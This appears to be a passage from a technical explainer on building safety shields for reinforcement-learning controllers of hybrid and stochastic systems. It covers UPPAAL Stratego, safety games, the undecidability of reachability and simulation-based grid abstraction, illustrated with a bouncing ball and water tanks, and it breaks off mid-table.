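# Safety shields built by simulation for hybrid and stochastic systems

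## Hybrid systems, shields and safety games

Reinforcement learning builds controllers by trial and error. A program tries actions on a machine or a model of it, receives a reward or cost after each, and gradually learns a rule that does well on average. Such a rule can still do badly in the worst case, which matters in a car or a power converter. A shield addresses this by specifying the set of actions that are safe in each state of the machine and blocking all others.

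Computing such a rule is routine when the machine has a finite and not too large number of states. Physical machines have infinitely many states, and they move continuously, change abruptly and are affected by chance. No general algorithm can compute an exact shield for them. A group at Aalborg University in Denmark has therefore developed a way to build approximate shields from simulations, but it is hard to determine how far these shields can be trusted.

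### A ball to keep in play

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) explains the Aalborg method using a bouncing ball. The ball's state consists of its height p in metres and its velocity v in metres per second, which is positive when the ball is rising. After t seconds of free flight, its height is p + vt − (9.81/2)t² and its velocity is v − 9.81t. When the ball hits the ground, its velocity changes direction and its speed is multiplied by a random factor between 0.85 and 0.97.

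Every 0.1 s a player chooses whether to hit the ball. A hit works only if the ball is at least 4 m up. If the ball is falling at less than 4 m/s, the hit drives it down at 4 m/s; if it is rising at speed v, the hit sends it down at a random speed between 0.9v + 4 and v + 4. The ball starts at rest from a random height between 7 and 10 m, and the player has to keep it bouncing for 120 s. The ball counts as dead once it is within a centimetre of the ground and moving at 1 m/s or less.

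This is a hybrid system because its state changes both continuously, following differential equations, and in sudden jumps (here the bounces and the hits). Because it also behaves randomly and a controller picks an action at intervals, it is a hybrid Markov decision process. Formally, such a process consists of a bounded set of states, a starting state, a finite set of actions, a period P between decisions, the immediate effect of each action, and a description of how the state then flows and jumps until the next decision. It also includes a cost for each step and the set of states in which an episode ends. The definition gives, for every state s and action a, a probability density T(s, a) over the possible states one period later.

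A run is a sequence s₀a₀s₁a₁s₂… of states and actions in which each state after s₀ has positive density given the previous state and action. A strategy is a rule that allows one or more actions in each state. A safety property is the set of states the system must never leave, which for the ball is every state where it is not dead. A run is safe if all its states lie in that set, and a strategy is safe if every run it allows is safe.

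Because the definition covers every run, a single run that reaches an unsafe state makes a strategy unsafe, however improbable that run is. But a run includes only the states at the moments of decision, so a violation that begins and ends within one period does not count. This does not matter for the ball, because a ball that dies during a period is still dead at the next decision.

### What a penalty leaves open

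Penalizing accidents is the obvious way to teach a learner safety, but it does not guarantee a safe strategy. Brorholt and colleagues tried it with UPPAAL Stratego, the Aalborg group's tool for learning strategies, setting a penalty of 1 for each hit and 1,000 if the ball stopped bouncing. The resulting strategy was unsafe and needed about 48 hits in 120 s.

Reinforcement learning can produce an unsafe strategy because it minimises expected cost. A 1-in-2,000 chance of losing the ball adds only 0.5 to the expected cost, which is less than one extra hit adds. If removing that chance takes an extra hit, the unsafe strategy has the lower expected cost. A larger penalty for losing the ball reduces the ​probability of loss that is worth accepting, but no finite penalty reduces it to zero. Training also covers a limited number of episodes, and a rare accident may not occur in any of them.

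In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the most useful current overview, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) stress that a learner has to explore to find out what its actions do, and that it can do harm during training before any penalty has had an effect. They sort the remedies into reshaping the reward, adding a second cost function as a constraint, and blocking unsafe actions as they come up, as shields do.

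### From traffic lights to learning controllers

The word "shield" comes from hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) proposed attaching a small component to circuits too complex to verify. The component monitors a circuit's inputs and outputs and corrects an output only when it would break a critical rule. Their example is a traffic light where a farm road crosses a highway. The light's controller may take into account the time of day, the queues and the weather, but the shield has to enforce only a few rules, such as never giving both roads green together and giving both red when an emergency vehicle approaches. Keeping both lights red forever would satisfy those two rules but be useless, so they also required minimum interference, meaning that the shield may depart from the original design only where it must, and as little as possible.

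In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017, published at AAAI 2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied the idea to controllers that learn. One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Water enters at up to 2 litres a second while the valve is open, and after each switch the valve must keep its setting for three seconds. Their shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. At 94 litres, one second of inflow would be safe, but the valve would have to stay open for three, which could fill the tank.

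Könighofer and colleagues place shields within the older field of supervisory control theory, which studies how a high-level controller may disable some actions of a lower-level one. Brorholt and colleagues note that UPPAAL Stratego also keeps a learner safe by limiting its choices. Practical use of shields has lagged behind the theory. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) attribute this to a lack of tools that fit the usual learning software, and to the effort and expertise needed to model the environment formally.

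### The safety game

Like the tank, the bouncing ball has states in which it has not yet failed but failure can no longer be prevented. For example, a ball at rest exactly 4 m up is just within reach of a hit, which sends it down at 4 m/s. It strikes the ground at about 9.7 m/s. If the bounce then takes the largest possible share of its speed, the ball climbs back to only about 3.5 m, out of reach of any later hit. It will bounce another dozen times before it counts as dead, so a shield that checks only for dead balls would detect the problem far too late.

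Researchers find such states by solving a safety game between a controller and an opponent that represents the environment. The controller picks an action, and the opponent picks any next state that the model allows after that action. The controller wins if play never violates the safety property. The game has no probabilities, so if a bounce can slow the ball by 15%, the opponent may choose that bounce every time. If the game has finitely many states, an algorithm can work backwards from the unsafe states and remove each state from which the opponent can force a loss. The remaining states form the winning region W.

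The most permissive strategy follows directly. In each state s of the winning region it allows

{ a : every state that can follow s under a lies in W },

that is, every action from which safety can still be kept. This set of actions is the shield. If it allowed one action more, the opponent could force a loss. If it allowed one fewer, it would restrict the learner for nothing.

Both claims hold only relative to the model. Alshiekh and colleagues prove minimum interference by showing that, for each action the shield blocks, some environment consistent with the model gives that action a positive probability of leading to a violation, whatever the learner does afterwards. The real environment may be less dangerous than that one, or more dangerous than the model allows. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a shield offers no protection against safety-relevant factors that its model omits.

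A pre-shield is active while the controller learns, so the learner chooses among safe actions from the start. A post-shield is added after the controller has learned and replaces unsafe actions in the finished strategy.

That is the Aalborg usage, and it is not universal. Könighofer and colleagues, like Pranger and Könighofer, distinguish pre-shields from post-shields by their place in the control loop. In their usage, a pre-shield takes a state and returns the set of allowed actions, while a post-shield takes a state and a chosen action and returns either that action or a safe substitute. A post-shield of this kind can run throughout training, as the "post-posed" shield of Alshiekh and colleagues does. Their method can also punish the learner whenever the shield replaces its action, but they warn that the final strategy may still contain unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place.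 A finding that pre-shields do better than post-shields is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the paper uses.

### Why an exact shield is out of reach in general

A safety game needs a finite number of states, but the ball has infinitely many. The usual solution is to divide the state space into a grid and treat each cell as one state of the game. The game has a move from one cell to another under an action if that action can take at least one state in the first cell to a state in the second after one period. Brorholt and colleagues prove that if the game includes every such move, a safe strategy for the game is also safe for the original system.

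Reachability analysis computes the states that a system can reach from a given set of starting states. If none of the reachable states is unsafe, the system is safe in every run from those starting states, including improbable ones.

For hybrid systems in general, this task is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Reachability is decidable for timed automata, which are finite machines with clocks that all run at the same rate. But Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) proved in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* that it becomes undecidable when just one stopwatch, a clock that can pause and resume, is added.

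Their proof makes such a machine imitate a computer program with two counters, each holding a whole number that the program can raise by one, lower by one or compare with zero. No algorithm can tell for every such program whether it will ever halt. The machine stores a counter value u as the clock reading 2^(1−u), so 0 becomes 2, 1 becomes 1 and 2 becomes ½. Raising the counter by one means halving the reading, and lowering it by one means doubling the reading. Henzinger and colleagues show how to do both using the stopwatch. The machine reaches a certain state exactly when the program halts, so an algorithm for reachability would also solve the halting problem for these programs. The clocks stay within a bounded range, but they can store arbitrarily large counter values because a real number can have unlimited decimal places.

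They also found a sizeable class of machines for which reachability stays decidable. In these machines, each variable changes at a rate between fixed bounds, variables are never compared with one another, and a variable gets a new value whenever the bounds on its rate change. The ball is not in this class because its height changes at a rate equal to its velocity, which keeps changing.

A shield has to look only one period ahead, but a time limit does not always make reachability decidable. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) shows that it does if no variable can decrease, but not if variables may both rise and fall. The ball is an easier case. Its motion in free flight is polynomial, and Brorholt and colleagues assume at most one bounce per period, so whether an action can take the ball from one cell to another can be written as a formula over the real numbers,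 which an algorithm can decide. However, that algorithm may take doubly exponential time, and it has to run for every pair of cells and every action. This method is not available if the equations of motion contain trigonometric functions.

A more fundamental objection is that the undecidability rests on infinite precision, which no physical machine has. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) proves that an algorithm exists for a bounded time and a bounded number of jumps if one tolerates an error δ, which can be arbitrarily small but not zero. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Abou El Wafa and Platzer, 2026) allows no such error, but considers only claims that remain true under a small enough disturbance, which in practice means writing x > 0 rather than x ≥ 0. It shows that every true reachability claim of this form has a proof that a computer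 can find. This is not enough to make a shield safe, because safety depends on knowing that no move is missing from the shield's list. A proof that the system can reach a cell adds a move to the list, but a search that has found no proof so far does not show that the move is impossible.

Building a shield for a general hybrid system therefore requires a compromise. One option is to use only models simple enough for exact answers. Another is to compute an overapproximation, a list that contains every real move and perhaps some false ones. This preserves the proof of safety, but the false moves may leave the controller with no safe strategy. Brorholt and colleagues instead fill in the list by simulation. Their method works for any model that a computer can simulate, but it may miss a real move, and the shield may then allow an unsafe action.

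Since solving the game no longer proves such a shield safe, the shield is tested by statistical model checking. This technique runs a model many times with random outcomes and uses the results to estimate the probability that a property holds, with a confidence interval. It needs only a simulator, but it doesn't guarantee that the property holds on every run.

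## Proved safety for timed games, then learned efficiency: UPPAAL Stratego

An older method from the Aalborg group proves safety by exact computation and uses simulation only to find the most efficient safe strategy. *Uppaal Stratego* (David, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) describes the tool that implements it.

UPPAAL Stratego takes a model with random behaviour and drops the probabilities, which leaves a timed game between the controller and an opponent. Its component UPPAAL TIGA computes the most permissive safe strategy for this game. The tool then restores the probabilities, restricts the model to the actions that the safe strategy allows, and uses reinforcement learning to find an efficient strategy within those restrictions. Finally, it uses statistical model checking to estimate how well the learned strategy performs. The safe strategy is thus a pre-shield in the Aalborg sense.

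### Clocks and timed games

A timed automaton is a machine with clocks and finitely many locations, and it is in one location at a time. Reachability is decidable for such machines. Conditions on the clocks determine when the automaton may move along an edge to another location and how long it may stay where it is. An edge can also reset a clock to zero. In a timed game, some edges belong to the controller and the others to the environment.

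UPPAAL's website illustrates this with an imaginary trip from Aalborg to Sydney that must take no more than 60 minutes. After up to two minutes of packing, the traveller chooses a bike, a car or a train. The bike takes 42 to 45 minutes. A timed automaton can model the bike ride by resetting a clock x at the start, allowing arrival only once x reaches 42, and not allowing the ride to continue after x reaches 45.

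The car takes 20 minutes in easy traffic, but it has a 1 in 11 chance of meeting heavy traffic, which can make the trip last up to 140 minutes. The train arrives within 6 minutes and takes up to 35 more to reach Sydney. It also has a 1 in 11 chance of being cancelled, after which the traveller can wait for another train or go home and choose again. The traveller controls the choice of vehicle, and the environment controls the traffic, the cancellations and the exact travel times.

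Users operate the tool by writing queries. Three of them create strategies for this trip:

| Query | What the tool does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `strategy GoSafe = control: A<> Kim.Sydney && time<=60` | Computes a strategy under which every run reaches Sydney within 60 minutes | Arrival on time is certain; the mean trip takes about 33 minutes |
| `strategy GoFast = minE (trip) [<=200] : <> Kim.Sydney` | Learns from simulations to minimise the expected trip time | Arrival on time has a probability of about 0.94; the mean trip takes 15.4 minutes |
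| `strategy GoFastSafe = minE (trip) [<=200] : <> Kim.Sydney under GoSafe` | Learns in the same way, using only actions that GoSafe allows | No simulated trip was late; the mean trip takes 22.4 minutes |

Under GoFast, the traveller takes the car, which is quickest on average. GoSafe rules out the car because heavy traffic, however improbable, could make the traveller late. It allows the bike, and also a train early on, while there is still time to go home and fetch the bike. Under GoFastSafe, the traveller usually takes the train. Simulations of GoFastSafe show only that the probability of arriving on time is above 0.99, but the computation of GoSafe proves that the traveller will arrive on time.

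In these queries, `A<>` means that a condition eventually holds on every run. For an ordinary safety property, the user writes `A[]`, which means that the condition always holds on every run. In UPPAAL's current documentation, *Syntax of Strategy Queries*, such a query is `strategy Safe = A[] safe`. A deadline is also a safety property, since the traveller must never be outside Sydney when the clock passes 60.

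### Replacing chance with an opponent

As in any safety game, the opponent may choose any possible outcome. The tool also ignores costs, which record what happens but do not influence it. Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues (2019) point out in *SOS* that safety depends only on which outcomes are possible (the support of the random choices), not on how probable they are. Dropping the probabilities therefore does not change which strategies are safe. Every run of the random model is also a run of the game, so a strategy that is safe in the game is safe in the model.

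The game still has infinitely many states, because a clock can show any real number. TIGA handles them in groups called zones. A zone is a set of clock readings defined by bounds on the clocks and on the differences between them, such as x ≤ 45 and x − y ≥ 2. Since all clocks run at the same rate, the readings that follow from a zone as time passes form another zone, so TIGA can compute with whole zones without approximation. *Efficient On-the-fly Algorithms for the Analysis of Timed Games* (Cassez, David and colleagues, 2005) proposes the first efficient algorithm that solves such games while exploring them, so it can stop long before it has explored every state. *UPPAAL-Tiga* (Behrmann, Cougnard and colleagues, 2007) describes how the first prototype grew into a full tool.

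It matters that TIGA can return the most permissive strategy and not just any safe one. David, Jensen and colleagues, in *On Time with Minimal Expected Cost!* (2014), demonstrate this with a process that has to finish within 210 time units. Its first step costs nothing and takes between 0 and 100 units, with every duration equally likely. The controller then has three ways to finish:

| Option | Time to finish | Cost per unit of time | Expected cost |
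|---|---|---|---|
| Start b at once | 20 to 140 | 2 | 160 |
| Start a at once | 60 to 120 | 3 | 270 |
| Wait for the environment to finish | 90 to 100 | 4 | 380 |

Without a deadline, the controller should always start b. With the deadline, b is safe only if it starts by time 70, because it may take 140 units, and a is safe only if it starts by time 90. Waiting is always safe. The most permissive strategy therefore allows all three options up to time 70, a or waiting from 70 to 90, and only waiting after 90. If the controller always takes the cheapest allowed option, the expected cost is

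0.7 × 160 + 0.2 × 270 + 0.1 × 380 = 204.

The deadline thus raises the lowest possible cost by 44. But if the user asks TIGA for any single strategy that meets the deadline, it returns the one that always waits, which has an expected cost of 380. A learner restricted to that strategy would have no choices left to optimize.

### Learning within the safe strategy

The first version of the learner, from 2014, first chooses at random among the allowed actions. It simulates many runs, keeps those with the lowest cost and fits a new strategy to the choices made in them. It then evaluates this strategy on fresh runs, and starts again from random choices if several attempts in a row bring no improvement. In the example above, it reached average costs between 203.7 and 206.3, depending on how it represented the strategy, compared with about 404 for random choice among the allowed actions. A result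 can fall slightly below 204 because it is an average over 2,000 simulated runs. On three small scheduling problems, the learner found the same strategies as an exact method in less than 70 seconds each, while the exact method took between 176 and about 8,500 seconds.

The drawback of keeping the lowest-cost runs is that some may owe their low cost to luck rather than good choices. David and colleagues had stated that their method converges to the optimal strategy, at least among strategies that either act at once or wait for the environment. But when Jaeger, Jensen and colleagues tried it on the bouncing ball in *Teaching Stratego to Play Ball* (2019), they saw no sign of convergence, and they blamed the selection of low-cost runs. They replaced the method with Q-learning and M-learning, which learn from every run. After 10,000 training runs with one ball, the median cost was 160 for the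 old method, 40 for Q-learning and 39 for M-learning. In a driving problem with three cars, however, the old method got worse with more training but still ended with a lower median cost than either new method.

Both new methods divide the state space into cells, with a separate division for each action. Each division starts as a single cell that contains every state. For each action a and cell ν, Q-learning stores an estimate Qₐ(ν) of the expected cost of taking a now and the best-looking actions afterwards. It also stores a count Fₐ(ν) of how often a run has taken a in that cell. When a simulated run takes a in ν, pays a cost c and arrives in a state s′, the method updates the estimate:

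Qₐ(ν) ← (1 − 1/Fₐ(ν)) · Qₐ(ν) + (1/Fₐ(ν)) · (c + min_b Q_b(s′)).

Here Q_b(s′) is the value stored for action b in the cell that contains s′. The new estimate is a weighted average of the old one and the value computed from the latest run. The count stops rising at a fixed limit so that new runs continue to influence the estimate. Jaeger and colleagues set the limit to 2, which gives each new observation half the weight.

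M-learning stores a model of the system instead. For each action and each pair of cells, it records how often the action led from the first cell to the second, and at what average cost. From these counts it estimates the probabilities P̂ₐ(ν, ν′) and average costs Ĉₐ(ν, ν′), and computes

Qₐ(ν) = Σ P̂ₐ(ν, ν′) · (Ĉₐ(ν, ν′) + min_b Q_b(ν′)),

where the sum runs over all cells ν′. M-learning makes full use of old runs, but after a split it has to relearn part of its model. Q-learning forgets old runs and adapts faster. With three balls, its median cost after 10,000 runs was 128, against 250 for M-learning.

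### When a cell splits

A large cell makes the controller act the same way in states that may need different actions. The learner therefore considers one possible cut through each cell in each dimension. In Q-learning, it keeps the mean, variance and number of the cost estimates observed on each side of each cut, and compares the two sides after every update. A statistic modelled on the t-test measures how far apart the means are. Another, modelled on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, measures how much the distributions differ, which they can do even if their means are similar.

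The learner splits a cell only after repeated comparisons of its two sides, because the estimates fluctuate and successive observations are not independent. It keeps a running score, weighted toward recent comparisons, for each of three findings: the first side has the lower mean cost, the second side does, or the means are similar but the distributions differ. When a score passes a threshold, the learner splits the cell, and each new cell starts with the statistics already collected for its side. Jaeger and colleagues call these tests heuristics because the data do not meet the usual statistical assumptions.

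They also prove two theorems about dividing the state space into cells. The first gives lower and upper bounds on the expected cost of the best strategy, based on the lowest and highest probability and cost of moving from one cell to another under each action. In one example, the best strategy costs about 48, and a division into three cells gives bounds of 23.6 and 152. According to the second theorem, both bounds converge to the true value as the cells shrink, if the number of steps is limited and the transition probabilities and costs are continuous.

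Neither theorem shows that the learner converges. No algorithm can compute the required lowest and highest values for stochastic hybrid systems in general, so the learner has to rely on simulated runs. Jaeger and colleagues leave open whether refining the cells during learning leads to the best strategy. They state that all their test models meet the conditions of the second theorem, but this is doubtful for the ball. A hit works only above a certain height, so its outcome is not a continuous function of the state.

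The refinement does not guarantee safety either, which Jaeger and colleagues say they do not directly address. The learner splits a cell based on apparent differences in cost between its parts, not differences in safety. An accident that never happens in the training runs does not affect the statistics, so it cannot cause a split.

A strategy learned under a safe strategy from TIGA is also safe, because the learner can choose only actions that TIGA has allowed. UPPAAL Stratego cannot check a learned strategy symbolically as it stands, because symbolic model checking requires a strategy made up of zones. David and colleagues therefore evaluate learned strategies by statistical model checking. They had also suggested approximating a learned strategy by zones, so that UPPAAL could check further properties.

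The current tool still uses partition refinement for continuous quantities. According to UPPAAL's documentation, users can also limit which quantities the learner observes. This can make learning much faster, but the learner may then never reach the best strategy.

### What the proof leaves out

TIGA's proof covers every run of the timed game, however improbable. But the only quantities that change continuously in a timed game are clocks, which all run at the same constant rate. Speeds, temperatures and water levels usually follow other differential equations. Before TIGA can compute a strategy, someone has to replace these quantities with integers that change in steps. In one cruise-control model, for example, a hand-written function updates the distance between two cars once a second. The differential equations can stay in the model, but UPPAAL uses them only in simulations, not in the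 proof.

The proof therefore applies to the original system only if the integers represent the system faithfully. Suppose a tank gains 0.4 litres a second, and the model rounds its level to the nearest litre after each second. A level of 10 litres rises to 10.4, which the model rounds back to 10. TIGA can correctly prove that the tank in the game never overflows, even though the real tank does. Even if the integers are exact at every decision, the system may become unsafe between two decisions and recover before the second.

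The set-based Euler method addresses both problems by replacing each continuous quantity with a lower and an upper bound. Euler's method approximates the solution of a differential equation by following its initial slope in a straight line, so from a state x̃ with rate of change f(x̃), it estimates the state after time t as x̃ + t·f(x̃). The set-based version also guarantees a limit on the error. If the true starting state lies within a distance r of x̃, the true state at every time t in the period lies within δ(r, t) of the estimate. The formula for δ uses three constants of the system, including a one-sided Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly two nearby solutions can move apart.

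The method then rounds the lower bounds down and the upper bounds up to integers and passes them to TIGA. The opponent may make any move that is possible from some state between the bounds, and the whole range must stay safe throughout the period. This requirement is stricter than Brorholt and colleagues' definition of safety for the ball, which covers only decision times.

Rounding outwards makes the proof valid but the controller more cautious. In the tank example, the upper bound rises by a litre every second, more than twice as fast as the water. In Ashok and colleagues' cruise control results, adding the Euler method increased the learned strategy from about 1.8 million to 5.9 million entries, which they then compressed into a decision tree. The rear car also followed less closely, and its total expected distance from the front car over a run rose about 42%, from 1,855 to 2,627.

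For some systems the bounds are too loose to be useful. *Guaranteed safe controller synthesis for switched systems using analytical solutions* (Goorden, Larsen and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a storm-water pond, and the bounds grew so fast that the computer could not store them. One likely reason is that the method uses the same error for all quantities. When it is not raining, the rainfall is exactly zero, but the method still gives it the error from the water level.

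Goorden and colleagues therefore use exact formulas for the solutions, where such formulas exist, and bound each quantity separately. They follow the solutions from every combination of lower and upper starting bounds and take the most extreme values. This method relies on their assumption that raising a starting value never lowers any quantity later. Cruise control violates this assumption because a faster rear car closes the gap. However, the distance depends linearly on the starting values, so the extremes still occur at those combinations.

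In the cruise-control example, the new bounds were as tight as possible. The Euler method came close to them only after the researchers divided each one-second period into 60 steps. For the pond, TIGA could now compute a safe strategy for the next five hours in two minutes, using 4.6 GB of memory on a laptop. It ran out of memory on a six-hour strategy, even on a computing cluster with 200 GB.

Neither version can produce a safe strategy for the bouncing ball. Both assume that sudden changes happen only at the end of a period, but the ball bounces whenever it hits the ground. Goorden and colleagues list such a strategy as a goal for future work.

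## Building a finite safety game from simulations

A simulator can easily handle a ball that bounces mid-period, so Brorholt and colleagues keep the safety game but find its moves by simulation. They simulate one period from a few sample states in each cell under each action, and record the cells where these runs end.

### The game on a grid

The user first chooses a granularity γ and divides each dimension of the state space into intervals [iγ, iγ + γ), where i is an integer. A cell combines one interval from each dimension, so its side length is γ. With γ = 0.02, one of the ball's cells contains all states with a height from 4 m up to 4.02 m and a velocity from 1 m/s up to 1.02 m/s. Each interval includes its lower end but not its upper end, so every state s lies in exactly one cell, written [s].

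The transition relation is the list of moves between cells. In symbols, cell C has a move to cell C′ under action a, or C →ₐ C′ for short, if

there is a state s in C and a state s′ in C′ with T(s, a)(s′) > 0,

where T(s, a) is again the probability density over the states one period later.

A small water tank shows how this works. Its level must stay in [1, 5). At each decision the controller turns a pump off, which lowers the level by 0.4 before the next decision, or on, which raises it by 0.7. With cells of width 1, the exact transition relation is as follows:

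| Cell | Levels after "off" | Cells reached | Levels after "on" | Cells reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2) | [0.6, 1.6) | [0, 1) and [1, 2) | [1.7, 2.7) | [1, 2) and [2, 3) |
| [2, 3) | [1.6, 2.6) | [1, 2) and [2, 3) | [2.7, 3.7) | [2, 3) and [3, 4) |
| [3, 4) | [2.6, 3.6) | [2, 3) and [3, 4) | [3.7, 4.7) | [3, 4) and [4, 5) |
| [4, 5) | [3.6, 4.6) | [3, 4) and [4, 5) | [4.7, 5.7) | [4, 5) and [5, 6) |

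The opponent may answer an action with any cell that the table lists for it. Let Φ be the set of cells that lie entirely inside the safety property, which here are the four cells in the table. The safe cells, which form the winning region W, are the largest set that satisfies

W = Φ ∩ { C : there is an action a such that every C′ with C →ₐ C′ lies in W }.

A cell is therefore safe if it contains no unsafe state and the controller has an action there that can lead only to safe cells. Because W appears on both sides, the equation can have several solutions. For the tank, the cells [1, 2) and [2, 3) form one solution, since the controller can keep the level between 1 and 3 forever. The largest solution contains all four cells, and choosing it avoids ruling out cells unnecessarily.

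To compute W, an algorithm starts with all of Φ and removes every cell from which every action can lead outside the current set. It repeats this until a round removes nothing. It must stop because there are finitely many cells and every earlier round removes at least one. It never removes a cell that belongs to a solution of the equation, because that cell has an action that leads only to cells in the same solution, and none of those has been removed before it. The remaining cells therefore form the largest solution. Brorholt and colleagues rely here on Tarski's fixed-point theorem.

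Each round extends the analysis one decision further ahead. The method began in a master's thesis, *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, 2022), which shows how the set of unsafe cells grows in the ball example. The cells first form a strip near the ground so thin that it is visible only under magnification, and eventually cover a large area of heights and speeds from which the ball might never again come within reach of a hit.

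The most permissive strategy has the same form as before, with cells in place of states:

ν(C) = { a : every C′ with C →ₐ C′ lies in W }.

For the tank, the first round removes nothing. The strategy allows only "on" in [1, 2), because "off" may lead to [0, 1), and only "off" in [4, 5), because "on" may lead to [5, 6). It allows both actions in the two cells between them. Similarly, most cells in the ball's shield are either unsafe or allow both actions, and the shield forces a hit only in a small area.

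### From cells to states

A controller can use this strategy, ν, as a shield by looking up the cell [s] that contains the current state s. The shield is then σ(s) = ν([s]). Brorholt and colleagues proved that σ is safe if ν is. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) adds the condition that the system must start in a safe cell.

To prove this, let s be a state in a safe cell, a an action that σ allows there, and s′ any state that can follow. By the definition of a move, [s] →ₐ [s′]. Since ν allows a in [s], every cell that a can lead to, including [s′], lies in W. Every cell in W lies inside the safety property, so s′ is safe. It also lies in a safe cell, so the same argument applies to every later step. The controller always has an allowed action, because every cell in W has at least one.

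The proof requires only that the relation contain every real move, so it also holds for an overapproximation. If a real move is missing, the first step of the proof fails for any s and s′ that only this move connects.

### How the grid makes a shield too cautious

The converse of the theorem is false, since a system may have a safe strategy even when the game on its cells has none. The grid does not record where the state lies within its cell. So even when the relation is exact, the opponent can make any move possible from some state in the cell, including moves that are impossible from the actual state.

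At a level of 4.1, for example, turning on the pump raises the tank to a safe 4.8. Turning it on at 4.6 would make the tank overflow, so the shield forbids "on" in the whole cell [4, 5). Without a grid, the most permissive strategy would allow "on" below 4.3 and "off" from 1.4 upwards. The grid therefore rules out "on" between 4 and 4.3 and "off" between 1.4 and 2, although both choices are safe there. With one large cell [1, 5), either action could lead out of the cell, so the shield would allow neither.

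These small losses can add up over many steps. Brorholt's thesis includes a random walk in which a player must cover a distance of 1 before 1 unit of time has passed. A fast move covers 0.17 and takes 0.05, a slow one covers 0.10 and takes 0.12, and each of these numbers varies randomly by up to 0.04. At worst, a fast move covers 0.13 and takes 0.09, so eight fast moves always win. Yet Brorholt found no safe action at the starting point with cells of side 0.1 or 0.05, while both actions were safe there with cells of side 0.02.

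Rounding explains this result. After every move, the opponent may assume that the player is at the shortest distance and latest time in the new cell. With cells of side 0.1, the guaranteed distance of 0.13 counts as only 0.10 and the time of 0.09 counts as 0.10, so the player runs out of time just as the distance reaches 1. Cells of side 0.05 give the same two numbers. With cells of side 0.02, a fast move counts as 0.12 of distance and 0.10 of time, and nine of them are enough. The moves of the random walk are simple enough to compute exactly without simulation, so all the excess caution came from the grid.

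Brorholt and colleagues (2024) give an example where the grid rules out every state. A point circles the origin at a constant distance, the only action does nothing, and the point must avoid a disc-shaped obstacle centred on the origin. Any point that starts outside the disc stays outside it. But with cells of side 1 and 1.2 time units between decisions, the state (1, 0) moves to about (0.36, −0.93), which lies in one of the four cells around the origin. The obstacle partly covers all four, so they are unsafe, and so is the cell containing (1, 0). The other cells next to those four fail in the same way, and the corner cells fail one round later because they lead to cells already removed.

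Finer cells reduce the problem, but halving γ in k dimensions multiplies the number of cells by 2^k.

### Finding the moves by simulation

Brorholt first tried to compute the ball's moves exactly by writing the set of reachable cells as a formula with quantifiers ("there is a state in this cell such that…") and then eliminating the quantifiers to get conditions that a computer can check quickly. This worked for a ball in free flight. When the ball could hit the ground during the period, eliminating the quantifiers by hand was not feasible, and the algebra program Maple produced intermediate equations hundreds of lines long without reaching a usable answer.

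The thesis therefore turned to simulation, and Brorholt and colleagues later stated the method for hybrid systems in general. For a cell C and an action a, the algorithm does the following:

1. Start with an empty set R of reached cells.
2. Take one of the n^k supporting points of the cell, sᵢ, where n is the number of points per dimension and k the number of dimensions.
3. Apply the immediate effect of the action to get a state sᵢ′. For the ball, a hit changes the velocity at once.
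4. Simulate the system from sᵢ′ for one period P, including any jumps on the way, and call the final state sᵢ″.
5. Add the cell [sᵢ″] to R.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the remaining supporting points, then record a move from C to every cell in R.

The algorithm runs once for each cell and action, and the result replaces the exact transition relation in the game. The rest of the method stays the same. If the outcome of an action is random, the algorithm must also sample the random values or assume the worst one.

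The supporting points form a regular pattern that is the same in every cell. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *UPPAAL COSHY*, which describes the current implementation, give the formula. In a dimension where the cell begins at ℓ and has width γ, the points are

ℓ + q · γ/(n − 1), for q = 0, 1, …, n − 1.

The last of these would fall on the upper end, which belongs to the next cell, so the tool moves it down slightly. With n = 4, a two-dimensional cell has 16 points, including one at or just inside each corner. With n = 1, the only point is the lower corner.

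The number of simulations is the number of cells times the number of actions times n^k. For the ball, the thesis used 520,000 cells, two actions and 256 points per cell, which makes about 266 million simulations. Each simulation takes little compute, because it covers only a tenth of a second and the program can calculate the moment of a bounce from a formula. Some simulations end outside the grid, since hits can send the ball very fast and very high. Brorholt let the shield allow both actions outside the grid, and made the grid large enough that the shield also allowed both actions in the cells near its top and sides.

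UPPAAL Coshy also uses the supporting points to decide which cells belong to Φ. A cell initially counts as safe if all its points satisfy the safety property. This can count an unsafe cell as safe if a small unsafe area lies between the points. The check is exact in the common case where the model has a dedicated failure location, such as one that the ball enters when it stops, because a cell never contains states from two locations.

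### Why it is called barbaric

Brorholt and colleagues liken their sampling to the "barbaric method", a term they credit to Oded Maler, a computer scientist at the French laboratory Verimag. According to a memorial talk by Donzé (2019), *From Sensitive to Formal Barbaric Systems Biology*, Maler used "barbaric" to mean "unsophisticated". For instance, he used it for his proposal to approximate a system's reachable states by running many simulations, when most of the field preferred elaborate theorems in geometry and analysis.

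Donzé and Maler's *Systematic Simulation using Sensitivity Analysis* gets more information from each run by calculating how strongly the trajectory depends on its starting state. The method uses this to judge how well a finite set of runs covers all possible starts. They write that in most cases this makes it possible to verify that a system avoids its bad states. The Aalborg algorithm records where the supporting points end up, but it does not check how well they cover the possible starts, and it assumes nothing about the states between them.

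### How sampling makes a shield too permissive

The sampled relation is an underapproximation. If the simulator is accurate, every move that the algorithm records is real, but it may miss others. The tank shows what this can do. With one supporting point per cell, the algorithm tests only the levels 1, 2, 3 and 4:

| Cell | "Off" from the lower corner | "On" from the lower corner | Sampled shield allows | Exact game allows |
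|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2) | 0.6, in [0, 1) | 1.7, in [1, 2) | "on" | "on" |
| [2, 3) | 1.6, in [1, 2) | 2.7, in [2, 3) | both | both |
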